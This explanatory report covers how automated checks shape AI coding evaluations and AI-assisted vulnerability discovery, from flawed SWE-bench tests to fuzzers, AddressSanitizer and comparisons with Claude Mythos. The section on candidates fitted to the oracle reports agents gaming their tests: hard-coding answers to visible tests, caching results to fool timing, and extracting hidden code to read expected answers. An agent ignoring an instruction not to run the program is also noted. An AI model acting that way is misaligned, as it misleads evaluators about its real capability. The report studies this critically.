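If the oracle rejects nearly every correct solution to a task, more attempts won't help, and the failures look like a weakness in the model. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported many such tasks in that benchmark. The company audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

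An audit found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4 percent of the problems it examined. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of the original programmer's solution. One test suite imported a function by a name that was not in the bug report, so a working repair without a function of that name failed immediately. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behavior that was not in the problem description. One bug report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often repaired the reported fault and failed the tests for the other two.

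OpenAI audited problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16 percent of it. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.4 nano, coverage on SWE-bench Verified stopped rising at 79 percent. The remaining 21 percent may include some problems for which the tests rejected a correct fix.

Flawed tests also favour models that have memorised the original repair. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory.

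OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, showed that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks were broken. Many had tests that were too strict, but others had tests that checked so little that incomplete repairs could pass.

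### Candidates fitted to the oracle

So far *f* has been a fixed rate at which wrong candidates slip through by accident. But a search that keeps whatever scores best also keeps the false passes, and a model that can read the tests can write a candidate to suit them. In either case wrong candidates may pass more often as the search continues. (Training against an oracle can teach a model the same habit, which is a separate problem.)

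*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. A hidden set of tests combined the same features, as real use would. Nearly all the agents' programs passed almost all the visible tests, but many failed a large part of the hidden ones. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and some widened it.

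The clearest case was a search for a C compiler. The agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It also wrote a 2,900-line program that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Selection was based only on the visible score, so the oracle caused the search to discard the genuine compiler and keep the program with stored answers.

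Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between the two scores as "reward hacking", their term for satisfying the measure instead of the purpose, but a programmer who wasn't good enough could leave the same gap. Their finding that weaker models have larger gaps is therefore poor evidence that weaker models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports mixed results on whether stronger models game tests more often.

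Better tests help only some of the time. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

Agents have also gamed measurements of speed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) tests agents on writing fast programs for graphics chips. Some agents wrote programs that calculated the result during the correctness check, saved it, and returned the saved copy during the timed run. The developers then rebuilt the timing system to block the common tricks.

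When a model games its tests, the resulting measurement can be nearly useless if nobody knows how to count the gamed runs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. The model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted such runs as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a reliable measure of the model's capabilities.

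## Crash detectors and the discovery of software vulnerabilities

Security researchers were pairing automated search with crash detectors long before language models could write code. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer generates millions of input files, feeds them to the software under test and checks for crashes. The fuzzer has no information about the software's purpose. It usually starts from a few ordinary files, changes them at random, and keeps any changed file that reaches code no earlier file had reached, because changing that file again may reach code deeper in the program. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for more than 1,000 open-source projects.

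In the cost formula (*a* + *c*) / *p*, a fuzzer's attempts and checks each cost a tiny fraction of a cent, so fuzzing can be worthwhile even when *p*, the chance of success per attempt, is minute. An AI agent's attempts cost far more, so it has to raise *p* to be worth the money. It does this by reading the code and writing an input meant to trigger a particular error. Both can use the same oracle, so comparing them shows what the model adds.

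### How AddressSanitizer works

Many of the worst errors don't cause a crash, so watching for crashes misses them. Programs written in C and C++ manage memory with few safeguards. If such a program reads one byte past the end of a list, it usually gets whatever lies next in memory and carries on, so a tester would notice nothing. An attacker may still be able to use the error to read secrets or take over the program.

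AddressSanitizer is the most popular tool for making these errors visible. It came from Google, where Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012), in *AddressSanitizer*, explained its design. For every eight bytes of the program's memory, the tool keeps one extra byte in a separate area called shadow memory. A shadow byte of 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes. A value from 1 to 7 means that it may use only that many, counting from the first, and a negative value means that it may use none. The compiler inserts a check before each read or write, and the check finds the right shadow byte with simple arithmetic:

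shadow address = (address ÷ 8, rounded down) + a fixed offset

Suppose a program sets aside 10 bytes for a list. The shadow byte for the first group of eight is 0, and the shadow byte for the next group is 2 because only two of its bytes are usable. If the program tries to read an eleventh byte, the check fails because that byte is the third in its group. The program stops immediately and prints where the error happened.

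Items in memory often sit side by side, so an overrun could land in the neighbouring item and look like a legal access. AddressSanitizer therefore surrounds each item with a forbidden guard zone, typically of 32 bytes or more. When the program releases a piece of memory, the tool marks it as forbidden and delays its reuse, which helps catch code that tries to use the memory after releasing it. These checks made programs 73 percent slower on average and more than tripled their memory use, which is too much overhead for most finished products but very little for an oracle.

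Serebryany and colleagues state that the tool "has no false positives", because it checks memory accesses as they happen against a record of what the program may use and doesn't have to predict what other inputs might do. There were a few false alarms during development. For example, the compiler sometimes merged two small reads into a larger one that crossed the edge of an item, so the developers had to restrict that optimisation. Some low-level code also reads forbidden memory on purpose, and programmers can exempt it. The Chromium browser needed one exemption of this kind.

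AddressSanitizer misses some errors. An access can jump over the guard zone into another valid item, or a program can access freed memory after the tool has put it back into use. The tool also can't detect errors in code that the input never runs. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, it is very nearly sound but not complete, which suits a search with many attempts.

### What an alarm proves

An alarm proves that one particular input made the program misuse its memory, but not that an attacker could supply that input or that any harm would follow. Fuzzers and agents usually send inputs through a driver, a small test program that calls one part of the software directly. In the finished product, other code may reject those inputs before they reach that part. Sometimes the error is in the driver itself.

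Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw of this type in FFmpeg, a library that most large video services rely on. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and at first restricted it to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem, because only a very unusual video triggers it. AddressSanitizer confirmed the error as soon as the model produced such a video. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, did not rate the flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to use in an attack.

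A crash detector can also make an error look less serious than it is. In 2024 a Linux kernel fuzzer reported a flaw as an illegal read, because the kernel's version of AddressSanitizer labels an error by the first illegal memory access. The same flaw then caused an illegal write, which is usually far more useful to an attacker.

Anthropic relied on the model and then on people to judge severity. Outside security experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 percent of cases and were within one level in 98 percent. Anthropic sends its most severe findings to reviewers first, so agreement may be lower for minor flaws.

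### A fuzzer and an agent with the same oracle

The Open Source Security Foundation's *CRSBench Results* compares a fuzzer with an agent on 304 flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. Each had three trials per task of up to eight hours each, and the agent could spend up to $30 on its model in each trial. The fuzzer found 80 flaws. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, found 244, of which 74 were among the fuzzer's 80 and 170 were flaws the fuzzer never triggered. Neither found the remaining 54.

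More fuzzing of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. The fuzzer succeeded in about 25 percent of single trials and found only 26 percent of the flaws in three trials combined, so it was finding nearly the same ones each time. Repetition helped the agent much more. It succeeded in 63 percent of single trials and found 80 percent of the flaws in at least one of three.

Both used the same type of oracle, so the 170 extra flaws are due to the agent, meaning the model together with its scaffold. That number may somewhat overstate the model's ability. OpenSSF's *CRSBench* explains that some of the flaws are artificial and others are real ones that were already public, and the model may have read about the public ones during training. A hybrid system that ran a fuzzer and an agent together found 12 of the 54 flaws that both had missed. The hybrid had a fresh set of trials, so the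 extra attempts may account for some of those 12.

OpenSSF then gave five agents the same prompts and a subset of 51 flaws.

| Model | Scaffold | Flaws found | Discovery cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 47 (92%) | $10.91 |
| GLM-5.1 | OpenCode | 43 (84%) | $2.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31 (61%) | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 30 (59%) | $1.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 23 (45%) | $1.09 |

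GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, found only four fewer flaws than Opus for about a fifth of the price. With a good crash detector, a buyer can get most of the results without the most expensive model. But the other three agents found far fewer flaws than GLM-5.1 and cost nearly as much per flaw, so the choice of model still mattered.

In most of these comparisons, the model and the scaffold changed together, so the table can't separate their effects. Only the two Claude models shared a scaffold, Claude Code. They also had the same prompts and type of oracle, and Opus found twice as many flaws as Haiku. But Haiku's trials cost a tenth as much, and the benchmark allowed only three per model, so it doesn't show whether thirty Haiku trials would have found as many flaws as three Opus trials.

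Agents differed less when they had to repair flaws. A repair succeeded if the inputs that had crashed the program no longer did and the program still passed its own tests. On the full benchmark, agents with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded in 86 or 87 percent of trials. Haiku was weaker here too, repairing 16 of the 23 flaws it had found.

### Three models in one scaffold

In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) ran three Claude models in the same scaffold on 77 targets from 43 open-source projects, each with at least one confirmed flaw. The models could read the source code, write inputs and see what happened when a driver with a crash detector ran them. Each model had 100 turns and 30 minutes per target. Opus 4.8 crashed 60 targets, Sonnet 4.6 crashed 50 and Haiku 4.5 crashed 35. Opus crashed every target that Haiku did and all but four of those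 that Sonnet did.

Sheng and colleagues limited access to the oracle in their benchmark because they wanted the score to depend on how well a model understood the target rather than on how long it could fuzz. Models have to submit their inputs one at a time and can't run a fuzzer against the graded program. The gap of 25 targets between Opus and Haiku is therefore good evidence of a difference between the models, but it might be smaller if the models had unlimited checks.

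A stronger model can also be cheaper to run. Opus cost $193 for the whole benchmark, less than Sonnet's $253, because Opus often stopped early while Sonnet tended to use all its turns. Haiku cost $43. The cost per crashed target was about $1.24 for Haiku, $3.22 for Opus and $5.07 for Sonnet.

No model crashed any of the other 13 targets, although the researchers had a crashing input for each one and the oracle could have confirmed a success. Each model had only one run per target, so it isn't clear whether the models can't crash these targets or would succeed with more attempts.

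The scores also depend on how the benchmark counts crashes. It distinguishes them by error type and by the names of up to three functions in the crash report. If a program reaches one flaw by several routes, the benchmark may count that flaw several times. To limit this, it credits a model with at most three crashes per target. A sanitizer can't determine whether two crashes have the same cause, and a person would have to study the code to find out.

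### Crashes of increasing severity

In Anthropic's internal test, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data, in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. They graded the worst crash the model could produce on a five-tier severity scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 performed about equally, each reaching the first tier 150 to 175 times, the second about 100 times and the third once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the first two tiers, a little over twice as many as either older model. It also produced a handful in the third and fourth tiers and ten in the fifth, the highest tier, which neither older model reached. The method of checking was the same for all three, so the model mattered most for the most severe results.

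A single run per entry point gives the older models no chance to make up for a lower success rate with more attempts, so the test shows how far apart the models are at equal numbers of attempts and not at equal cost. (The next section covers tests of much smaller models by the security companies AISLE and Semgrep, and the one after that covers working exploits.)

Even Mythos Preview relied on repeated runs. Anthropic ran it about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for just under $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

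### The Firefox reports

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to look for memory errors in Mozilla's Firefox browser. It sent Mozilla 112 bugs, and all of them were real. Carlini and colleagues credit AddressSanitizer, which let them discard the model's mistakes before anyone at Mozilla saw them.

The same model did much worse in a test by ZeroPath, which sells AI tools for finding flaws in code. *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6, working outside any larger system, found at most a quarter of the vulnerabilities that lay within a single C function. The model also raised many false alarms, and its findings varied from run to run. Comparing the two results doesn't isolate the oracle's effect, because the tasks were different and ZeroPath has an interest in showing that a model needs more software around it. But the results fit the idea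 that the perfect record on Firefox came from the sanitizer and not from the model's judgement.

A better model found more vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, tests with Mythos Preview led Mozilla to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times the number Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 148. Some of the increase may come from a larger search. The ratio also implies that Opus 4.6 found at most 27 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148, so most of the 112 real bugs it found probably weren't security problems.

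### Flaws that do not crash

A login page that lets people in without a password can run without crashing or making an illegal memory access. Security researchers call this a logic flaw, meaning that the code does something its designers meant to forbid. No general oracle can detect such flaws, because what is forbidden differs from one program to the next.

Mythos Preview found many logic flaws, including ways to bypass logins and weaknesses in widely used cryptography software. Carlini and colleagues say that the model can reliably distinguish what code is supposed to do from what it actually does. They acknowledge that without a crash to check, they lose their near-perfect way of confirming its findings. Finding logic flaws therefore depends much more on the model and on the people who review its reports than finding bugs that cause crashes does.

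Real flaws are rare, so even a fairly accurate judge would raise mostly false alarms. In the 2025 conference talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt compares the search to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the test is 99 percent accurate, only about 1 percent of positive results are correct. Letting the agent run commands doesn't solve the problem by itself. One agent concluded that it had broken into a server and read the password file, but because of a typing mistake it had read the file on its own machine.

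Dolan-Gavitt works at XBOW, a company that builds AI agents to test web software by attacking it. XBOW's solution is to build an oracle for each type of flaw. In the simplest version, testers hide a long random string where no outsider should be able to read it, such as another user's private profile. If the agent returns the string, it has got past a barrier. A program can confirm this by comparing two pieces of text, so the check doesn't need a person who understands what should be private. The agent has practically no chance of passing by guessing the string.

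This requires a private copy of the software or the cooperation of whoever runs it. Where XBOW can't plant anything, it asks the agent for evidence of the flaw and tests that evidence with ordinary code. These checks are easier to fool. Dolan-Gavitt describes three times when a model satisfied a badly written check without finding a real flaw. XBOW can demand stronger evidence, but then it misses some real flaws that the agent can't fully demonstrate.

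XBOW attacked each of many publicly available web programs 100 times for every type of flaw it sought. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more waiting. Finding the people responsible for the programs and sending them reports had become the hardest part to automate. Almost half of the reported flaws were of one type, in which a malicious link makes a website run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. XBOW can check for this type automatically and without anyone's cooperation. The flaw is also common, but the high proportion suggests that such a search finds the flaws its oracles can confirm.

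The method can find some logic flaws. After testers planted strings by hand, an agent found a way around the access rules of Redmine, a project-management program. But a hidden string can only show that someone read something, so it can't detect a flaw that lets a customer pay the wrong price. It can also raise false alarms. Many programs for home storage devices deliberately let users read any file on the device, so an agent that finds the string there has used an intended feature, not found a flaw.

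### Reports that people have to check

The maintainers of curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, have had to deal with reports of possible vulnerabilities that are easy to produce but laborious to check. Phones, cars and televisions all contain curl, and there may be 30 billion copies in use. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads its development, explains in *The pressure* that members of its small security team verify each report, assess its importance and write a fix.

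In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which offered rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. It paid out more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities. At first, over 15 percent of reports proved correct. In 2025 this fell below 5 percent, which Stenberg attributes to a flood of poor AI-generated reports and to people who exaggerated whatever they found in the hope of a reward. The team has to check about seven reports for each real vulnerability at 15 percent, and twenty at 5 percent. In terms of the cost formula, the searcher makes the attempts (*a*) but the maintainers do the checks (*c*), so the searcher has little reason to stop. The project ended its bounty in January 2026.

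The reports then improved. *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of an April 2026 post by Stenberg, puts the share of correct reports back at 15 to 16 percent, with signs of AI use in nearly all of them. Better models and the end of the rewards could both explain the change. The workload did not shrink, because by May the project was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate.

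Mythos Preview's first scan of curl produced five vulnerabilities that the accompanying report called "confirmed". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The AI had confirmed its findings by inspecting the source code again, so the model was in effect its own oracle. The contrast with the 112 Firefox reports is striking, even though five is a tiny sample and the Firefox reports only had to be real bugs.

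Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than the AI tools the project had already used. But those tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and had presumably found the easier flaws first.

A larger batch arrived in November 2026, when Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities, along with material for reproducing them. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post by Stenberg, reports that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the fix proposed in the last report would have created the vulnerability it described. The scanner therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91 percent), but only five (11 percent) were vulnerabilities. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered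 the second figure.

People still have to decide whether a flaw matters. Stenberg complains that AI models often reach an error through combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Since October 26, 2026, the project has handled all but the most serious reports in public to spread the work. In his post *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites outsiders to challenge the project's decisions.

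Anthropic's scanner had also found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. curl could use memory it had already freed, which is one of the errors AddressSanitizer detects. The bug report included a complete demonstration, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. The team rated the severity as high but not critical, because a successful attack depended on so many conditions that a crash was the most likely outcome.

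Such memory errors are now a minority of curl's vulnerabilities. In a November 2026 post, Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed so far that year. A memory checker would have had little chance of catching the other 67. Years of fuzzing have probably removed many of curl's memory errors, so such errors are likely to make up a larger share of vulnerabilities in less-tested C programs.

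## The dispute over whether small models match Claude Mythos

Restricting access to Mythos Preview achieves little if anyone can download a cheap model that finds the same flaws. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, argued in April 2026 that such models can already do much of the work. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, wrote in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the lasting advantage lies in "the system, not the model", meaning the software and security expertise around the model. He thinks many adequate models looking everywhere will find more bugs than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

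This is again the argument for repeated attempts, which holds only if there is a reliable way to discard wrong answers, and AISLE's first tests didn't include one.

### AISLE's tests

Fort tested models on two flaws that Anthropic had publicised. The first was 17 years old and in the FreeBSD operating system, where a function copies data from the network into a fixed-size buffer without checking that the data fit. Fort extracted this function from the source code, told eight models that the data came from the network, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the overflow. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

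The second was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which is much subtler. A missing check lets in a number so far out of range that two comparisons that should be mutually exclusive both come out true. Fort graded the eight answers from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b's answer explained the whole chain and proposed essentially the real fix, and Kimi K2's earned an A−. The other six fell short, including the answer from Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD but here concluded that the code was robust. The prompt gave a strong hint by suggesting that the models consider what happens when numbers wrap around. Fort acknowledges the hints and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve when scanning a full codebase.

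After publication, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when given the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable version, but also in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired one. Only GPT-OSS-120b was correct in all six of its runs.

A program that called every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test. If one function in a thousand contains such a flaw, the formula for accepted candidates and the error rates from Fort's second test imply that about one report in 670 would be correct. The true proportion is probably higher, because a repaired function looks more like a vulnerable one than ordinary code does. Fort accepted that such a model would overwhelm maintainers with false reports, and took this as further evidence that the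 surrounding system matters.

### Semgrep's reply

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, responded ten days after the Mythos announcement with *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It describes tests of the same two flaws with five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Most of these are much stronger than the models in AISLE's tests. Each model had eight runs with the whole file containing the flaw and eight with only the relevant function.

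Across 80 whole-file runs, the models named the right function as their main finding three times and never described either flaw completely. On FreeBSD, Opus reached the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after reporting something else.

When given the single function, Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini recognised the nature of the FreeBSD bug in all eight runs, and Qwen did so in seven. On OpenBSD, Gemini missed the flaw in every run, while the other four models always found at least part of it. Only four of the 40 OpenBSD runs covered all three parts of the flaw, and in one of those DeepSeek then concluded that the code was safe.

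Semgrep concluded that none of the models could find the two vulnerabilities "without extremely revealing hints". That overstates the difficulty of finding the FreeBSD flaw, unless providing the vulnerable function counts as such a hint. The two companies' results are more alike than their headlines, because in both sets of tests models given the right function did well on FreeBSD and unevenly on OpenBSD. The wording of the question also seems to matter, since DeepSeek R1 found the FreeBSD overflow in all of Fort's runs but in at most four of Semgrep's eight, although both companies gave it only the function.

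The companies' conclusions match their commercial interests, though that doesn't settle who is right. AISLE sells a system that can use many different models, so it gains if the choice of model matters little, whereas Anthropic sells Claude Mythos and gains if it matters a lot. Semgrep reported that using conventional software to pick out promising code before asking a model works better than giving the model whole files, and it sells products that do something similar.

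### Narrowing, checking and triage

Accounts differ on whether any of these models could run code. Fort says AISLE's could not, since each test was a simple question to the model with no tools. Semgrep says its whole-file test follows Anthropic's method. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone with a background in penetration testing, says Semgrep ran its models in Claude Code with various tools. Semgrep's own account mentions only a simple prompt and does not describe a model building or running either operating system.

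Mythos Preview worked under very different conditions. Carlini and colleagues explain that the model first rated each project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated. They could run the program, add debugging code and test their suspicions, with AddressSanitizer to confirm memory errors. Finally, a fresh copy of the model read each report and judged whether the bug was real and interesting.

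The dispute involves three kinds of help for the model. Narrowing, or choosing which code the model examines, raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Checking means testing a suspected flaw with an automated oracle, such as a crash detector. Triage means judging which reports are real, reachable by an attacker and worth fixing. A model or a person can do triage, but either can accept a bad report or reject a good one.

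| Test | Narrowing | Checking | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, isolated functions | Researchers chose the function | None | None |
| Semgrep, whole files | Researchers chose the file | None described | None described |
| Semgrep, single functions | Researchers chose the function | None described | None described |
| Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview | Model ranked the files | Running the program, with AddressSanitizer | Second agent, then people for the most severe findings |

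Fort's first tests show that small models can often recognise a flaw once someone else has done most of the searching. Because none of the models had a crash oracle, the tests can't show how much one would help a small model.

Checking also depends partly on the model, which has to write an input that causes the crash. In Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), the company's founder argues that the model's biggest advance is its ability to write working exploits, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real and lets people ignore the model's false findings. The post also quotes a security engineer whose agent built its own oracle after being told not to run the program.

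### Small models on whole codebases

A model can narrow the search itself. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes tests in which GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 received a whole file, planned how to divide it into chunks, and sent a separate agent to examine each one. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in three out of three runs. Opus also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three, although it had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Dividing the file is the most likely explanation for the improvement, though the set-ups also differed in other ways.

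The model still mattered, since GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. Neither model fully reproduced the FFmpeg flaw or one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library. The FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, and Vidoc, which sells a tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, doesn't report how many false alarms came from the other 41.

An independent developer got less encouraging results without this chunking. *Will It Mythos?*, a post on the blog I've done some things, tested several models on nine bugs that Mythos had found, giving them the right file for each bug and basic tools but no hints. Several models could identify each bug when pointed directly at it. When the models had to search the file themselves, they all did worse than the developer had expected, though each had only one run per bug.

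Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, drops the narrowing. It describes a deliberately simple scanner called nano-analyzer, which reads every file in a project. For each file, a small model writes a briefing, looks for flaws in a second request, and then reviews each finding several times. The model can search the project for text but can't run code.

Fort first tried it on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, running six models three times each. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm about it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20b, which had been wrong about the repaired function every time in the earlier test, was now right about it every time, though it missed the real flaw once. Triage probably explains much of the improvement, but the prompts had also changed.

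The scanner then ran GPT-5.4 nano over the FreeBSD kernel, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of findings survived the model's triage, and Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, previously unknown bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. Another was an apparent memory error about 26 years old, for which the team built a demonstration with AddressSanitizer. So the reviewers did use an oracle, but only at the end of the process. The computing for all these experiments cost less than $100, not counting the reviewers' time.

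An outside test shows how much work that review can take. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar ran the same scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20b. Both seemed to miss the known flaw. Gemma cited a safety check that wasn't in the code, while GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw but voted against it in triage. A single run was a poor measure of either model, because on repeated runs Gemma caught the flaw all 17 times and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in triage 11 times out of 14.

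False alarms were harder to eliminate. In Gemma's first run, the scanner marked 30 findings as valid, but only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the known flaw. The Firefox reports filtered with AddressSanitizer contained no false alarms, although those reports came from a much stronger model.

clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model had to trace each suspected flaw back to a point that an attacker could reach. This cut the 30 findings to five, and when clearbluejar submitted the known flaw separately, the filter kept it five times out of five. The remaining findings still needed checking by hand. clearbluejar sells a course on building such systems, but has published the code and results.

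### Fort's answer to the critics

The forum critique objects that the FreeBSD flaw is a textbook error of a kind that models have probably seen many times in training. A model that finds it may therefore still miss flaws like the one in OpenBSD, which Fort's follow-up doesn't claim to have rediscovered. The critique also says that commentators credited AISLE with more than it had shown. For instance, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the company had replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller models. According to the critique, Schneier is apparently an adviser to AISLE.

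Fort replied on the forum by pointing to new flaws in real projects. Mythos Preview's first scan of curl led to one confirmed vulnerability, and AISLE then found six more, including one that dated from 2001. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes a second round in August, after Stenberg had announced that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing further. AISLE sent 29 reports, and within days curl's maintainers accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort also counts three FreeBSD security advisories for each company in spring 2026, in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*.

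This is better evidence than any test on a known flaw, because nobody had the answers in advance and independent maintainers decided which findings were real. It supports the claim that AISLE's full system can compete with Anthropic's, but it doesn't show that small models can match Mythos. AISLE doesn't name the models behind these discoveries, and Fort wrote in his first post that the company has used a range of models, including Anthropic's. Finding flaws that an earlier scan missed also doesn't prove that the second scanner is better. Anthropic's scanner went on to find further vulnerabilities in curl that autumn, as the previous section described.

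Fort relies heavily on CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A CVE is a useful sign that a flaw is real, but CVE counts are a poor way to compare how much two systems have found. Anthropic (2026) reports that by November 2 it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. Its findings had received only 230 CVE entries, and it knew of only 629 that maintainers had patched. The AI company Cohere bought AISLE that month, which may have changed AISLE's incentives.

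### Different models with the same help

A fairer comparison would give Mythos and its rivals the same narrowing, checking and triage. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure and security company, came close to this when Anthropic invited it to try Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scaffold that splits the search into narrow tasks and typically runs about 50 agents at once. The agents can write, compile and run code to trigger a suspected bug. A separate agent then tries to disprove each finding, and another checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw.

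Cloudflare reports that other leading models in the same scaffold found "a fair number" of the same bugs as Mythos, but tended to describe a bug and stop without establishing whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos wrote a test, ran it, read the failure and tried again. Cloudflare's comparison suggests that the models differed less in noticing flaws than in using an oracle to prove them, though it gives no counts and didn't include very small models.

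If so, Mythos should have less of an advantage on flaws that produce no observable crash. A later benchmark, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), tested models on one such type, flaws that let a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. Mythos found 20 of 144 known flaws in four codebases, or 13.9 percent, and ranked 15th out of 17 configurations. GLM 5.2, an open model, found 16.0 percent at $4.29 per run, and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2 percent.

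The ranking is weak evidence about Mythos itself. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep used a different method to match the product's findings to the known flaws. The scaffold also strongly affected results. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in the best of three scaffolds as in the worst, a wider gap than between any two models in the main ranking. Semgrep included its own product in the scaffold comparison and acknowledges its interest in the result.

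## Exploits and network intrusions

An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to make software do something it should refuse to do, such as run an attacker's commands. The security researcher Sean Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, predicted that a group's ability to write exploits and break into networks will soon depend on how many tokens it can pay for and not on how many hackers it employs. (Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and providers charge by the token.)

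### Heelan's conditions

In Heelan's view, an agent can solve a task by spending more tokens if it can search for a solution and verify it quickly and accurately, all without human help. The verification requires an automated oracle. The search depends partly on the model, which has to understand the result of each step well enough to choose a sensible next one.

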